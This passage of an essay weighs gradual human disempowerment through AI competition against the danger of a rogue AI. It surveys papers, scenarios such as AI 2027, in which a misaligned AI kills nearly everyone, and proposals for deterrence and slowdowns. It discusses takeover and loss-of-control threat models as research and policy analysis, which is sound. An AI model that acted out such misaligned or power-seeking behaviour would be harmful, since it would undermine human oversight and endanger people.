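The selection argument predates the policy change. Its main ideas go back at least to 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in the last days of January 2025, before the Paris summit and six months before the Action Plan. Trump had revoked Biden's order about a week earlier, but six people could hardly have written a long paper on economies, cultures and states in that time. The policies may have affected how readers received the paper, but hardly how it was written.

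The case made in "Gradual Disempowerment" does not depend on American politics. In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, its coauthor David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that he did not especially fear one particular party taking power and keeping it. He expected competition to constrain any party so tightly that it would end up disempowering its own population.

At least three writers or groups of writers explicitly connected the policy turn to a danger from competition itself. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, did so at greatest length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts that countries compete, but he thinks deregulation fails to deliver what its supporters promise because leads disappear too quickly.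 By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If every country holds the belief he criticizes, "each nation's sprint for advantage guarantees collective vulnerability".

Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation is less secure, since he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. A car maker that has to meet an emissions standard is only loosely comparable to a company that has to prove an AI will not deceive it. The long-term danger he describes is also AGI that nobody can control, which he treats as a result of competition.

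Rendall and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion. They quote the Trump administration's wish to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and warn that a race could end in defeat by a rival, war or loss of control to AI. They come close to the selection argument once, when they write that states will demand AI that increases their power. They expect such AI to crowd out systems built with other priorities, and they think this could be catastrophic even if the AI is aligned.

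Mowshowitz came closest to the three-step reasoning. After the Paris summit, he wrote that even if people solved the technical problems, "at this rate, we'd lose anyway". He had earlier asked, in his essay on the disempowerment paper, how anyone who thought a pause impossible could hope to limit the use of AI. He never quite combined these points into a claim that the policies of 2025 had made selection the main danger.

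Others blamed the policies or the race for more ordinary carelessness. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) described a "deregulatory wind in DC" that encouraged the people in charge of risky AI to press ahead. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised the Action Plan for not addressing AGI, and mentioned "structural risks", which it defined as harms from conflicting incentives and from interactions among many AI agents. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that talk of an arms race had lowered the safety standards for military AI. They partly blamed AI safety organisations for dwelling on speculative existential risks, and wanted AI to meet the existing standards for other safety-critical systems.

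*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts and listed competitive dynamics as a separate risk. But it defined the risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems", so the worry is again about faulty AI. One anonymous expert thought the race increased lobbying for deregulation. If so, deregulation is partly a result of the race and isn't independent evidence that the race cannot stop.

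There are several other reasons why interest in the selection argument might have grown:

- AI agents became useful. It is much easier to imagine AI replacing managers and officials when it can carry out long tasks alone, which the chatbots of 2023 could not.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same week as the revocation. Mowshowitz wondered whether R1 might already have left humanity with no way out that it would be willing to take.
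- The paper was clearer than what came before. Mowshowitz said he had been trying to make a version of the argument for some time "with little success", and he credited the paper with making it more formally and credibly.
- It also reached a wider audience. A version appeared as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Position*, in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

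The spread of agents seems the strongest of these explanations for why interest lasted into 2026, because people could see it in their own work. Without figures on publications or funding over time, it is hard to say how much the policy turn added.

### The same race, other conclusions

People who took the race just as seriously in 2025 mostly concluded that the danger was a rogue system, a war or both. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as AI takes over AI research. China steals the weights of an American model, which leaves the Americans little time to work on safety without losing their lead. In one ending they keep racing, and a misaligned AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down long enough to fix the misalignment, and a small committee ends up with enormous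 power.

Abiri cites the scenario to argue that arms control becomes less likely as a race speeds up, which pushes governments towards coercion. Some of the people behind the scenario nevertheless kept working on agreements. The organisation behind *AI 2027* published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Rendall and his co-authors list it among proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium.

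The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international halt. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a lead over rivals would not be enough, because safety problems might take years or decades to solve and nobody can foresee all of them. Developers need to move slowly to notice and solve these problems, so "racing sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". The institute's researchers also drafted the treaty with restrictions on AI research and chip exports. They agree that a continuing race would be disastrous and conclude that governments must stop it, which assumes that governments are able to.

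In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that countries deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and combined it with efforts to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists. The three also warned, in a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote, that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

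Hendrycks wrote one of the main statements of the selection argument in 2023. The race did not lead him to give up on preventing a rogue system. But deterrence would do little about selection, because if it worked, it would preserve several rival powers, none of them dominant, whose companies and armies could go on replacing people with AI to keep up with one another.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects might not work either. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction will not threaten war over it. AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side could believe that it was ahead, or that it was about to lose everything. A rapid, visible breakthrough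 might make leaders take the threat seriously, but by then they would be deciding in a crisis.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in June 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead by spending time on safety. Rendall and his co-authors reply that China might strike first, that Washington might not use its lead for safety, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

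The selection argument strengthens the last of those objections. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader thought an American victory less likely to concentrate power than a Chinese one, because the United States is a democracy with a strong tradition of individual rights. Another replied that anyone relying on this must first address the argument that AI could erode democracy itself. That seems right. If governments treat citizens well partly because they need them, a country that wins the race with AI that makes citizens unnecessary could weaken the democracy and individual rights it meant to protect.

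A person can also dislike the race but approve of much of the policy. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz noted that the plan opened in "Full Racing Mindset", but his usual complaint was that its provisions were too weak to achieve their aims.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

By September 2026 the race had continued for another year and a half under the same federal policy, and the most prominent call for a slowdown, Amodei's, was still based on the fear of losing control. He gave two reasons, self-improving AI and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and neither was gradual displacement. He did list "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but he treated competition as something that aggravates other dangers, writing that a commercial race to the bottom could make all the risks worse.

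The simplest explanation is that he had new evidence about rogue behaviour and none as dramatic about displacement. Alignment researchers also have an obvious use for an extra year, but it is less clear how anyone would use one to prepare for the gradual loss of human influence. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic sells AI that does people's work, so limits on replacing people would shrink its market, whereas more safety testing delays its products.

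Either way, his reasons are weak evidence about whether the selection argument is correct, but they do matter for what a slowdown would achieve. If outside evaluators confirmed that a model was well aligned, his plan would have succeeded, and firms would have good reason to trust the model with more of their decisions. In Mowshowitz's terms, a slowdown designed for Phase 1 could get people safely to Phase 2 no better prepared for it than before.

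### What each diagnosis asks for

| | If a rogue system is the main danger | If competition is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Alignment, interpretability, and tests that a model cannot recognise | Measuring how much influence people have, and designing institutions that serve people they no longer need |
| Rules for developers | Testing before release, embedded evaluators, protection of model weights | AI that tells ordinary users the truth and helps them organise |
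| Rules for users of AI | Limits on what agents can reach without supervision | Taxes on income from AI, human decisions in important areas, limits on AI owning assets |
| International agreement | A limit on the pace of development until safety work catches up | Common rules on use, so that countries which protect people do not fall behind |

Both diagnoses are reasons to slow frontier AI development and to make sure outsiders know what AI companies are doing. A researcher worried about selection would want to know how capable the models are, and also how far companies and governments have already replaced people. Truthful AI helps with both concerns, because people need honest answers from a system to judge whether it is safe and to notice that they are losing influence.

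The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Someone who fears a rogue system may want only a few closely supervised developers. Rendall and his co-authors mention proposals for a single international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on 1940s plans for controlling atomic energy. But anyone who fears that ordinary people will lose their influence has reason to worry about such a monopoly, because whoever ran it would need nobody else. Spreading powerful AI widely would give more people a share of the power, but it would also let more of them release something dangerous.

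The two also compete for researchers and money. Work on selection is at a much earlier stage, which Duvenaud calls "beta". In his interview with Wiblin, he described plans for an index of how much control people are losing, and for training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers could check how well those models predict later events, then use the same methods to forecast the effects of present policies. He also wanted people to treat the principles that developers build into AI as seriously as national constitutions. A trusted index might give voters and governments an early warning, though none of these proposals would stop a firm from replacing its staff.

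The formula for the two phases gives a rough idea of how to divide the effort. People keep control only if they get through both phases, so:

chance of keeping control = (1 − R) × (1 − S)

In the hypothetical race that mainly damages safety work, R is 40% and S is 50%, so the chance of keeping control is 30%. Cutting R by ten percentage points raises that chance to 35%, and cutting S by ten points raises it to 36%. The gains are nearly equal, so the better focus is whichever cut is easier to achieve. Progress on one danger also makes progress on the other more valuable. If alignment researchers cut R to 10%, a ten-point cut in S would raise the chance of keeping control by nine points instead of six.

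On these numbers, it would be a mistake for alignment researchers to abandon their work because the race looks permanent. It would also be a mistake to postpone work on selection until alignment is solved, because by then AI may have replaced many of the people whose bargaining power could have secured better rules. The field studying selection is so small that a few more researchers could make a large difference, although nobody yet knows which of its projects would reduce S.
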